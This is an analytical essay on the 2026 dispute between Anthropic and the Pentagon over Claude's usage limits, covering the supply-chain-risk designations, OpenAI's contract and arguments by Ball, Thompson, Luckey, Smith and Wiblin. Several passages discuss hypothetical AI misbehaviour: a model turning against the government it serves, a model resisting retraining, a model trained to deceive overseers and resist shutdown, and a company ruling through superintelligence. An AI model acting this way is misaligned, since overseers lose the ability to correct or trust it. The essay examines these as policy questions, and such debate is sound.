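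Rozenshtein compared this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, holding that the government was asking for power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The government would have had a better case against Anthropic, because the law the FBI relied on was much older and vaguer. But it would also have faced a free speech objection. Courts have not settled whether a developer's training choices express its values. If they do, forcing the developer to reverse them may be compelled speech.

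It was never entirely clear which of these orders Hegseth had in mind. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* reported that the department might try either, and quoted an expert who said both would be "without precedent" under the Act. Hegseth chose designation instead, so no court had to rule on either order.

### The posts of 27 February

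Amodei publicly refused the demand the day before the deadline and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael responded on social media by calling him "a liar" with "a God-complex". Four senators, including the chair and ranking member of the Armed Services Committee, urged both sides to keep talking.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

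At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". His own department, however, would keep receiving Anthropic's services for up to six months. Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the American military used Claude in the campaign.

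According to the R Street Institute, Axios reported that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at the moment Hegseth posted. One unnamed source familiar with the talks said the deal would have let the government collect and analyse Americans' location data, browsing history and financial information. If that account is accurate, the surveillance exception mattered in practice, whatever the department had said in public.

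Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". On Monday, 2 March, the Treasury secretary announced that his department was ending all use of the company's products.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three prohibited uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely matched Anthropic's exceptions.

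The contract was less strict than it appears from that list. It let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and mostly defined the limits by reference to existing rules. For example, the system could not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule required human control, this clause did not prohibit the use. Anthropic wanted the limit to apply regardless of what the rules allowed.

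OpenAI said the contract fixed the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to those rules would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for the main directive on autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without giving a date. It is therefore debatable how well the limit on autonomous weapons would survive a change of policy.

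OpenAI relied more on technical controls. The department would reach its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI would run its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement did not allow. These controls gave OpenAI more practical ability to detect and block forbidden uses than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The department accepted them while accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto.

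The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had singled out. They also agreed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

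OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy observed that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every developer.

### The letters of 3 March

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from the department, dated 3 March. Each cited a different law, and neither included the broad contractor ban from Hegseth's post.

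One letter relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a military purchasing law. The letter barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The law defines the danger it covers as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

The other designation relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), this letter applied to all the company's products that fell within the law's categories of technology and purchases. It took effect at once and would last until Hegseth changed or ended it in writing. The law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Courts later set aside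 the first designation and upheld the second.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it claimed a role in approving operations. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the executive's question about the military operation. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during combat. The company answered that it had no access to models once the department had installed them.

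On 5 March Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The same day, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. He also told them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

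Hegseth had not withdrawn his post, so contractors faced a public order much wider than the formal one. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, while Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look for other suppliers. Palantir would have to stop using Claude in Maven Smart System, a military platform then used in the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

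Negotiations had continued. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day the press published a memo that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. In it he called OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and accused the department of lying. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone on 5 March, and Michael announced that evening that there were no active talks. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March.

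### What each version would have required of a cloud company

Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic, offer Claude to their own customers and sell services to the Pentagon. Each also owns at least 10% of Anthropic.

| The company's activity | Under Hegseth's post | Under the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Renting computers to Anthropic | Stop, or give up military business | Continue |
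| Selling Claude to a hospital | Stop, or give up military business | Continue |
| Using Claude to write its own commercial software | Stop, or give up military business | Continue |
| Keeping its shares in Anthropic | Unclear, but possibly sell | Keep them |
| Supplying Claude as part of a Pentagon intelligence system | Stop after a transition of up to six months | Stop, with removal within 180 days |
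| Using Claude as a tool to write software for the Pentagon | Stop, or give up military business | Allowed by the first designation, but not by the second |

The post would have made the company choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic would have lost the computing power it needs to operate if its cloud suppliers had all chosen the Pentagon. The letters let the company keep both customers as long as it kept Claude out of its Pentagon work.

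The last row of the table is the hardest to apply. Government lawyers later said in court that the section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software, even for a national security system. Mondaq lists this among several concessions. But the section 4713 designation let the department ban contractors from using Anthropic's products in any work for the department. The cloud company would therefore need to know which of its engineers had used Claude on which project. It might find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep separate tools for defence and commercial work.

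### What Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic estimated that the full designation and accompanying restrictions would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Bloomberg reported in March that the company was on track for annual revenue of almost $20 billion, so even a $2 billion loss would have been about a tenth of that.

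Anthropic gave these figures when asking a court for help, and based them on the assumption that it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. The letters alone would have cost it much less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thought that defence and government work made up a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and that even the indirect losses from cautious customers would be small.

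Some of those indirect losses did occur. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. The dispute seems to have made Claude more popular with consumers. More than a million people signed up each day in the first week of March, according to the company, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

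## March 2026: the case that the punishment was illegitimate

Dean Ball made one of the fullest cases against the penalties. He had recently worked for the administration that imposed them, as an AI adviser in the Trump White House and the main drafter of its AI Action Plan. He set out his case in *Clawed* (Ball, 2026), a 2 March essay, and developed it in interviews with the columnist Ezra Klein (*Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, The New York Times, 2026) and the economist Russ Roberts (EconTalk, 2026).

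Ball conceded to Klein that the Pentagon could reasonably reject usage limits on principle, and that political leaders, not Amodei, should decide when autonomous weapons are ready. If the two sides could not agree on terms, he said, the normal solution was to cancel the contract. But he objected to the threat to Anthropic's existence. The blogger Scott Alexander took much the same view in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (Alexander, 2026), which he wrote while the penalties were still threats.

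### Cancelling a contract and destroying a company

Neither writer laid the argument out step by step, but it has four premises:

1. A seller may refuse a buyer's terms, even when the buyer is the military.
2. The buyer can fully protect itself by ending the contract and keeping the product out of the work that other suppliers do for it.
3. Any harm the buyer does to the seller beyond that is punishment.
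4. The state may punish a refusal to deal only if a law forbids the refusal.

No law or order required Anthropic to sell Claude without its two limits. If the premises are true, the government had no right to threaten the company for declining.

Ball based the right to refuse on private property. He imagined the military asking Google for individual search data from all over the world, to use as it liked, and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it objected. The government would pay, but Google could neither set terms nor refuse, and Ball thought private property would then mean nothing. Alexander argued that the social contract is just the Constitution and the ordinary laws, which include freedom of contract and of conscience. He thought nobody has a further duty to help the military with what they believe is an attack on citizens' freedoms.

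Governments often override companies' wishes, and the law can take away a company's right to refuse, but it had not done so in this case. Electricity companies must serve customers they would rather not serve, and drug makers cannot sell medicines on whatever terms they please, but those companies follow rules that the state published beforehand and that also bind their competitors. Hegseth's order of 9 January told his own officials what to put in contracts and gave developers no duty to sign them. The Defense Production Act might have created such a duty, but the government never issued an order under it.

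Ball acknowledged that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have been enough to protect the Pentagon, which could still have depended on Claude through Palantir. Ball called this concern "totally reasonable" and proposed two remedies. The Pentagon could advise contractors not to accept policy limits from their own suppliers. It could also add a clause to its purchasing rules that banned such limits on AI for classified work and gave subcontractors a fixed time to waive them. Ball accepted that if Anthropic still refused, it would lose all classified military work, direct and indirect.

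The department would also have lost a model it valued highly. Alexander thought this loss was small, because OpenAI and Google had competing models and connecting one of them to classified systems would be merely annoying. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, also saw little difference between the leading models, noting that users preferred the best one to its lower-ranked rivals only about six times in ten. Ball thought the loss was larger and told Roberts that national security would be weaker without Claude. But the loss cannot justify a ban on Claude, because the ban causes it. At most, it could justify making Anthropic continue to supply the military, and that case would be much stronger if one developer had a model that nobody else could match.

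The argument needs evidence of motive, because officials who did more harm than protection required may simply have been too cautious. One sign of a punitive motive is Hegseth's offer to drop both threats if Anthropic signed. Ball pointed out that the government had not designated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer he described as linked to the Chinese military. Rozenshtein and Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, described the measures as retaliation against a company for asserting its rights under a contract. They thought the government also wanted to frighten the other AI labs into being more accommodating, and compared its conduct with its attacks on Harvard University and several law firms.

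On this evidence, Hegseth's post of 27 February was punitive. Stopping a defence contractor from renting computers to Anthropic, or from using Claude to answer its commercial customers, does not protect any military system. Ball said Hegseth had announced that he intended to commit "corporate murder". By Ball's reading, the post would have cut Anthropic off from new chips as well as rented computers, and forced Google, Amazon and Nvidia to sell their stakes in the company. Ball doubted that Hegseth had the power to do this, but thought the message to investors was the same either way.

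The letters of 3 March are harder to condemn on Ball's premises, because they mostly kept Claude out of military work, and he agreed that the department could do that. His own proposal would still have been fairer to Anthropic, because it would have covered every supplier, applied only to classified work, let a company return by waiving its limits, and not labelled anyone a potential saboteur. Ball argued that even the narrowest designation treats a company like a foreign adversary. On EconTalk he asked whether Microsoft would have become the company it is if the Pentagon had designated Windows a supply chain risk in the early 1990s. He also warned, in a comment that thezvi quoted, that calling the narrower designation "backing down" could encourage officials to go further. These harms are real but much smaller than the one the post threatened, and the charge that the government tried to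 destroy Anthropic depends mostly on the post.

The demand that the government cite a law forbidding the refusal rests on the rule of law. Alexander thought that if the Pentagon found a law compelling Anthropic to cooperate, the company should either obey or disobey openly and accept the penalty. He therefore considered the Defense Production Act a less bad option than designation. To use it, the government would have to publicly force unwilling scientists to build a surveillance programme, and Congress might then reconsider the law. Alexander regarded these political consequences as a proper check.

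The two laws that allow designation, which the government could cite in its defence, are about sabotage and don't make it an offence to turn down a contract. Rozenshtein and Wittes added that no statute lets the government forbid business with any company that deals with a blacklisted one. If officials sincerely believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, they could say they were protecting the military rather than punishing anyone, and the argument would again depend on their motives.

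Alexander overstated one danger when he wrote that designation would let the government destroy any company without legal review. Anthropic was in court within days and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* recounts.

Ball also argued on grounds of policy rather than legitimacy, predicting that the punishment would do wider damage. Investors would charge AI companies more for capital, and foreign customers would trust American technology less. When he was in government, foreign officials sometimes complained that American policy swung wildly every four years. He would tell them to think of themselves as dealing with Microsoft, which was far more stable than the US government. Chinese technology companies cannot offer that reassurance, because people assume the state controls them.

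### Private limits on the military

Ball was one of many people who disliked the penalties but also disliked the idea of a company deciding how an army may use its equipment. He compared two terms that a manufacturer might attach to a fighter jet. The first would void the warranty if the jet flew above its certified altitude, and the second would forbid the air force to fly it above that altitude. Ball considered the first a technical limit and the second a policy, and thought the military should probably not agree to such policies.

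By this test, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly technical, while its limit on surveillance was closer to pure policy. Ball pointed out, however, that no law separates the two kinds of limit, and that military contracts are full of restrictions. Starlink, for example, limits the countries where its satellite service can be used. The Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted Anthropic's terms. That may have been unwise, but the terms were not a gross departure from normal defence contracting.

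Roberts pressed the point with a harder case, in which a company sells the government a nuclear warhead and then withholds it because it disagrees with the reasons for a war. Ball found the contractual comparison fair. He could imagine Anthropic insisting that the military use Claude only in wars that Congress had declared. He granted that the government had a good point about such terms, but said it could make it without trying to destroy the company. Ball's reply is sound on contract terms. If a term usurps public policy, the government has a good reason to reject it, and rejecting it ends the usurpation. But the reply does not address the technology analyst Ben Thompson's broader claim that no state can tolerate an AI company becoming an independent power.

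Ball would have preferred Anthropic to refuse to sell anything for classified use until Congress had passed laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He told Roberts that it should have said so in 2024, while a friendlier administration was in office. His main criticism was that the company had rushed into national security work when nobody else wanted it and Claude could not yet do much. He thought Anthropic had partly invited the conflict. He admitted that waiting would have left the military with worse technology, and Klein added that a less careful developer would eventually have taken the work.

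Schneier, a security technologist, and his co-author Sanders judged Anthropic more harshly. They wrote in The Guardian on 3 March that the company "knew what they were getting into" when it partnered with Palantir in 2024 and when it later accepted the Pentagon's money. They could admire Amodei's stand but considered it mostly posturing. They argued that because the leading models were so similar, a reputation for morality was worth money, perhaps more than the lost contracts. They also thought the Pentagon was entitled to demand products that suited its needs, since it buys things that kill people, such as tanks and hand grenades, and these have no ethical guard rails.

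Yet Sanders and Schneier reached Ball's conclusion about the penalties. They argued that both sides were free to walk away, that parting was probably best for each of them, and that only the Pentagon's "vindictive threats" were out of place. They wanted Congress to restrict military surveillance or autonomous weapons if the public objected to them, and to strengthen the legal protections in procurement if the public objected to the government bullying suppliers. Their article is useful support for Ball's argument because they thought Anthropic had the right to refuse the contract even though they did not trust its motives.

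Anthropic's decision to seek the work does not weaken that right much either. A company that seeks military work accepts the risk of losing the contract. But as Alexander stressed, the Pentagon was the side that wanted to change the agreed terms. If doing business with the government also meant risking destruction, careful companies would stay away. The Argument described this as the obvious lesson for every other AI developer.

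### Alignment as a political act

Ball's second argument concerns what a developer does when it gives a model values. It arose from a defence of the designation that Klein had heard from people in Trump's circle. They worried that Claude, running inside Palantir's or Amazon's systems, might decide that the government threatened democratic values and turn against it. Klein noted that a Democratic president could one day say the same about Musk's xAI models.

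Ball thought this was a real problem, though nobody knew how large. He did not object to a government saying that it distrusted a model's values, whatever they were, and removing the model from its own systems and from the work its contractors did for it. If the government went further, he thought, it would be punishing people for their moral views.

Ball based this conclusion on how developers align models. No list of rules can cover every situation a model will meet, so the developer has to train it to use judgement. Ball compared this to raising his newborn son. Telling the model to obey the law does not solve the problem, because American statutes are so broad that almost anything might break one or be authorised by another. Klein asked whether a developer could tell the model to assume that any order from a senior official was lawful and virtuous. Ball answered that models are too capable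 to follow such a rule mechanically, and that crude rules make them worse. As an example, he said that a model ordered to be aggressively un-woke ends up speaking well of Hitler.

Somebody has to choose a moral outlook for the model. Ball called this choice a philosophical, political and aesthetic act, and an act of speech. He wanted many developers to make different choices, so that no single philosophy would dominate. He told Klein that if a government says a company has no right to exist unless its model holds the values the government prefers, "that is fascism". He did not mean this as a partisan attack, and told Roberts that the left would probably do the same things in a more gentlemanly way.

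Many business decisions express values and are still subject to regulation. A restaurant that serves only vegan food out of conviction must still pass its hygiene inspection. Ball's argument is consistent with this. Under it, the state could close the restaurant for having rats, because the argument rules out only punishment for the values a business expresses, such as closing the restaurant because it is vegan.

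Some lawyers have tried to turn the same idea into a constitutional claim. In June 2026, five civil liberties and industry groups supported Anthropic in court with FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression. They argued that the government therefore cannot force a model to operate without safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper which articles to print.

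Özden, then a law student, argued in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026) that the trained model is itself an expressive work. He started from *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden compared Claude to such a website. Anthropic's staff write a long statement of values, known as Claude's constitution, and train the model on it. During training they must judge, for example, whether the model is refusing too often and when it has become too preachy. Özden preferred this argument to the claim that Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech, because if only the answers were protected, the government could make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, and then run the model itself.

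Özden pointed out a gap in the comparison. Both sides in *303 Creative* had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the justices never decided what makes a product expressive. A court would have to decide that for an AI model.

Alan Rozenshtein, who opposed the penalties, thought the free speech claim went too far. Brown (2026), in *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?*, quotes his objection that the government must be free to reject a tool because it dislikes the tool's output. If the output is protected speech, rejecting it for that reason could count as retaliation. The brief from FIRE et al. suggests this worry is justified, since a footnote calls even the decision to stop contracting with Anthropic "highly suspect" because of the motive. Ball wanted the government to keep its freedom to reject a tool, so his distinction between cancelling a contract and destroying a company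 is easier to defend as a view about legitimacy than as a free speech doctrine that might forbid both.

### Contract limits and trained refusals

Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract, and the Pentagon, which already had Claude Gov, was asking for different terms. Özden wrote that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution. His argument from values would apply more directly to a refusal trained into the model, or to an order to retrain it.

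A contract limit is mainly a refusal to take part in something. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the same law blog as Özden's, argued that punishing someone for refusing to be complicit is not automatically punishing speech. But it found evidence that officials were also reacting to what Anthropic had said, such as Hegseth's complaint about its "sanctimonious rhetoric". FIRE and its allies replied, in effect, that the usage policy reinforces the values Anthropic trains into Claude and expresses the same judgement. Anthropic may well have written the policy for that reason, but a landlord's ban on smoking also expresses a judgement, and few people would call a law overriding it censorship.

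Such a claim also faces legal obstacles. *Does the First Amendment Protect Anthropic from Hegseth* predicted that judges would defer to the government on national security and its choice of suppliers. It also noted that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in her separate opinion in *Moody*, seemed to doubt how far a company expresses itself through decisions it leaves to AI.

Anthropic could avoid most of these difficulties. As Brown pointed out, a court might find retaliation based on the company's public statements alone, without deciding whether an AI model is speech. The argument about cancelling and destroying also applies to a contract limit whether or not the limit counts as expression, because it depends only on the right to refuse terms.

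The argument from values matters more when the state demands retraining. Alexander wrote that Claude resists retraining for harmful purposes, so forcing Anthropic to retrain it that way would be like ordering parents to beat a well-raised son until he would kill on command. Someone who doubts that a model resembles a child can still accept part of the argument, because Anthropic's staff would have to build something they object to.

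### A developer who trains a dangerous model

Ball told Klein that private actors, not the government, define what alignment is. Taken literally, that would protect a developer who trained a model to help anyone make a nerve agent. Ball did not go that far, since he told Roberts that the government has some role in preventing catastrophic misuse, and told Klein that a human must be legally responsible for whatever an AI agent does. His first argument would not protect such a developer either, because Congress could pass a general law against supplying the model, and the government could then punish anyone who broke it.

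Özden tested his theory with an imaginary company called Murderbot, which sells robot bodyguards in 2036. It trains them to believe that deadly force may be justified against someone who threatens their owner, and they kill innocent people by mistake. Congress could respond by banning anyone from training a civilian AI to kill. On Özden's theory, this law would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, in which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. Congress could instead ban civilian robots from killing people. The company could then comply by retraining the model, adding a filter, or building a robot physically incapable of killing. Özden thought this second law would avoid strict scrutiny because it concerns what the robot does.

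Özden contrasted this with a hypothetical "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model to support the current president. The First Amendment would not stop Congress from passing it if training had no protection at all. Özden accepted that strict scrutiny would sometimes be an awkward burden on safety laws, but thought leaving training unprotected would be worse. He also expected most of the rules that Anthropic itself had supported, such as requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, to avoid strict scrutiny because they do not specify which values a developer must teach. Rozenshtein warned that protecting everything an AI does would make much of the economy impossible to regulate, but this is therefore too strong as an objection to Özden's version.

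The distinction between values and conduct is less helpful when the values are the danger. Suppose a developer trains a model to deceive its overseers and resist being shut down. The model may behave perfectly until it can do serious harm, so a law that punishes only harmful conduct could apply too late to prevent it. Regulators could require tests for such tendencies, and a neutral testing rule might easily survive a court challenge. But a law against training the model would regulate values. The government would have a very strong interest in preventing a catastrophe, and on Özden's theory it would still have to persuade a court that no narrower law would work.

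## March 2026: the case that the state may subdue a developer

Ball's case depends on a company's right to refuse the government's terms. In early March 2026, three commentators questioned whether an AI developer can keep that right. Ben Thompson based his argument on power, Palmer Luckey on democracy, and Noah Smith on the state's monopoly on force. Thompson and Smith had doubts about the administration's conduct, and none of the three arguments depends on Hegseth having behaved well.

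### A company as a rival power

Thompson, a technology analyst, set out his argument on 2 March in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He started with international law, which he called fake because nobody has the power to enforce it against states. What one country can do to another depends on their relative strength. The United States could bomb Iran, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make it a far more dangerous target. Thompson thinks domestic law also depends on force in the end. He told TBPN, an online technology talk show, that he ultimately pays his taxes because otherwise someone with a gun would come to his house.

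Thompson then borrowed a comparison from Amodei, who had said in January that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson argued, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy the company. He reasoned that, to the extent that AI is as important as nuclear weapons, a company that keeps the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the armed forces. In his view, either Anthropic "accepts a subservient position relative to the U.S. government" and leaves the decisions to Congress and the president, or the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei".

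Thompson did not want the company destroyed. He hoped it would be an American champion in AI, and he thought Hegseth's post went further than the law allowed. He also conceded that current models were obviously not powerful enough to rival the military. His argument is therefore about future AI, and it depends on two conditions that did not hold in March 2026. Models would have to become so powerful that whoever controls them could resist the state, and one company, or very few, would have to control them.

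A defender of the argument could reply that a government should act before a company is able to resist it. Thompson gave a reason to expect the problem to grow. The atomic bomb began as a government project, but AI needs hundreds of billions of dollars in investment each year, which developers can recover only by selling to everyone. The government is therefore just one fairly small customer, and the technology begins as private property, so any state control has to come later. Governments can also track and intercept nuclear material much more easily than software.

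Rob Wiblin gave one of the most detailed replies in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had called for more government oversight of AI for years. He accepted that powerful states may well behave as Thompson described, but he thought Thompson had moved from predicting such behaviour to excusing it. People can foresee that an official will abuse a power and still object when it happens. Anthropic's resistance was also not obviously pointless, since much of the technology industry opposed the designation and lawyers thought the company had a good chance in court. Wiblin recorded the episode on 25 March, the day before Anthropic won its preliminary injunction.

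Thompson had partly answered this objection in advance. On the day the essay appeared, he told TBPN that it was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in the text. When he called an independent AI power intolerable, he meant that people with power would not tolerate it, not that he himself wouldn't. On this reading the essay is a warning to Anthropic, and Wiblin's objection does not refute it. But the argument then shows only that the state probably will subdue a company, not that it would be justified in doing so. Thompson does also write that he would rather the government held this power than Amodei, but his reason is that the government is elected, not that it is strong.

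Wiblin also doubted that fear of a rival power explained what the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had singled out the company that had worked with it most readily, and carried on dealing with the others. A government that believed companies were building the equivalent of private nuclear weapons would presumably make rules for the whole industry, to stop incompetent developers from building them and to prevent leaks to China. It would also ask Congress for new laws and try to keep AI researchers on its side.

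OpenAI and xAI did not become less powerful by agreeing to all lawful uses, though Thompson could say that they had taken his first option by doing so. If OpenAI's models became as dangerous as nuclear weapons, OpenAI would still have them. It had also kept its own safety controls on the department's use, so it was not completely subservient.

Thompson's own essay suggests a third option. He argued that AI would be safer if many people had it, because the best defence against AI is more AI, and he criticised Anthropic for opposing models that anyone can download. If comparable models were widely available, no single developer could rival the state, and the government would have less reason to destroy one.

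The nuclear comparison fits only part of the technology. The journalist Derek Thompson, interviewing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggested that it holds for uses that resemble weapons but not for making office workers a little more productive. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued that Anthropic and other developers had brought the problem on themselves by comparing AI to nuclear weapons for years. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control anything that powerful. Anthropic's own use of the comparison makes it awkward for the company to reject it, but does not show that it is accurate.

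### Who should interpret the limits

Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argues from the vagueness of contract terms, so his argument does not depend on AI being anywhere near as powerful as a nuclear weapon.

If a contract forbids autonomous weapons except for defence, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. In a post that Stratechery quoted, Luckey asked whether it counts as defensive to protect an asset during an offensive operation, or to station a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers its presence aggressive. He thought even a ban on targeting innocent civilians had the same problem, since people disagree about who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A company that sets such terms gets a say in how a war is fought, even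 though voters cannot remove its executives.

According to Fortune (2026), Luckey said that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond what the law and elected leaders require is really asking for a "corporatocracy", in which executives would have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy".

The argument is strongest if the company interprets the terms while the military is using the model. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov because it could not see how the department used it. Officers made the daily judgements, and the company could object only if it found out later. Michael's account of the December meeting, if accurate, supports Luckey.

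The Takshashila Institution thought the military was most likely using generative AI to help with text, code, analysis and simulations, not to make decisions to kill. If so, most of Luckey's hard cases about weapons had not yet arisen. The surveillance limit was more immediate, since models could already combine records the government had bought.

Wiblin agreed that a military would find it simpler to have suppliers without moral objections, and thought this might be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. But he argued that Luckey had conflated the public's right to choose leaders who make decisions about national security, which democracy does require, with a duty to supply labour and products for whatever purpose the government chooses, on the government's terms, or face destruction. Wiblin considered the freedom to refuse such work part of democracy, and pointed to China and North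 Korea as states that do not allow it. He added that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

Wiblin's principle needs a qualification, since democracies sometimes compel people to work. They conscript soldiers and summon jurors, but under general laws passed by a legislature. Luckey seems willing to compel companies in a similar way. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People* reports that Luckey cited President Truman's order taking over the railways. That precedent would support making a company supply the military, which goes well beyond rejecting its contract terms. But Truman later lost the steel case because he had acted without Congress. Hegseth, an appointed official, likewise made his demand for all lawful uses through instructions to his own department. If elected leaders should decide,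 Congress has at least as good a claim to do so as Hegseth.

### What the public wanted

Wiblin also said that the public wanted companies to be able to set limits. He relied on a survey by The Economist/YouGov (2026) of 1,563 adult US citizens, conducted from 6 to 9 March with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. It asked people to choose between two statements:

- 25% chose the statement that the military "should be able to use AI tools any way it wants".
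- 44% chose the statement that AI companies should be allowed to limit what the military does with their tools.

Another 32% were not sure. YouGov (2026) reported that Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%.

The wording probably helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon had asked to use AI for all lawful purposes, not "any way it wants". Surveys with different wording still found more support for the company than for the Pentagon. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found that 42% of voters would let a company decide how the military uses its software, and 23% wanted the two sides to compromise. Only 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agreed.

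ITIF, a technology policy think tank, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) the day before Hegseth's deadline. Among people who knew of the dispute, 50% said penalising Anthropic would be government overreach, and 35% said it was necessary for national security. Among Republicans who knew of it, 39% said overreach and 44% said necessary. ITIF cautioned that most Americans had not yet thought much about these issues.

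These results make it hard to argue that the Pentagon was enforcing the public's wishes against a company. But they do not refute Luckey's argument, because he wants the decisions made by leaders whom the public can vote out, and elected leaders may do unpopular things. Someone who rejects his claim that the government speaks for the people would struggle to use the survey to show what the people want, because a third of respondents had no opinion.

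### Private superweapons

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, accepted Thompson's conclusion but based it on a theory of the state. The argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* runs roughly as follows:

1. A state needs a monopoly on the use of force. If a private army can defeat it, it can no longer make laws or protect the public.
2. States therefore restrict which weapons people may own. Nobody may own a nuclear bomb, because even one would let its owner destroy a city.
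3. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb.
4. A company that insists on full control of frontier AI is therefore asking for the right to own a nuclear bomb, and no state should be expected to grant it.

Smith, a friend of Amodei's, thought that if Anthropic built a superintelligence and could control it, Amodei would be the "Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted the title. If several companies succeeded, their heads would rule as warlords, with governments as their subordinates. Smith expected any state to try to take some kind of control over frontier AI once it seemed likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. In his view, Anthropic could try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and there was "no third option".

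This would describe a real company only if its models could overpower the state, or at least do enormous damage before the state could stop them, and only if the company controlled them. If it could not control them, the danger would come from the AI itself, and putting the company under new management might not help. In March 2026 Anthropic still depended on other companies' data centres and on electricity that the authorities could cut off, which made it much easier to stop than someone with a hidden bomb.

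Smith also treats the ability to use force as the same as using it. The monopoly in Weber's definition of the state is on the use of force, and Anthropic had not used force against anyone or claimed a right to. Like a gun maker that will not sell to the army, it may have inconvenienced the state by refusing to supply a tool for two purposes, but it was not competing with the state.

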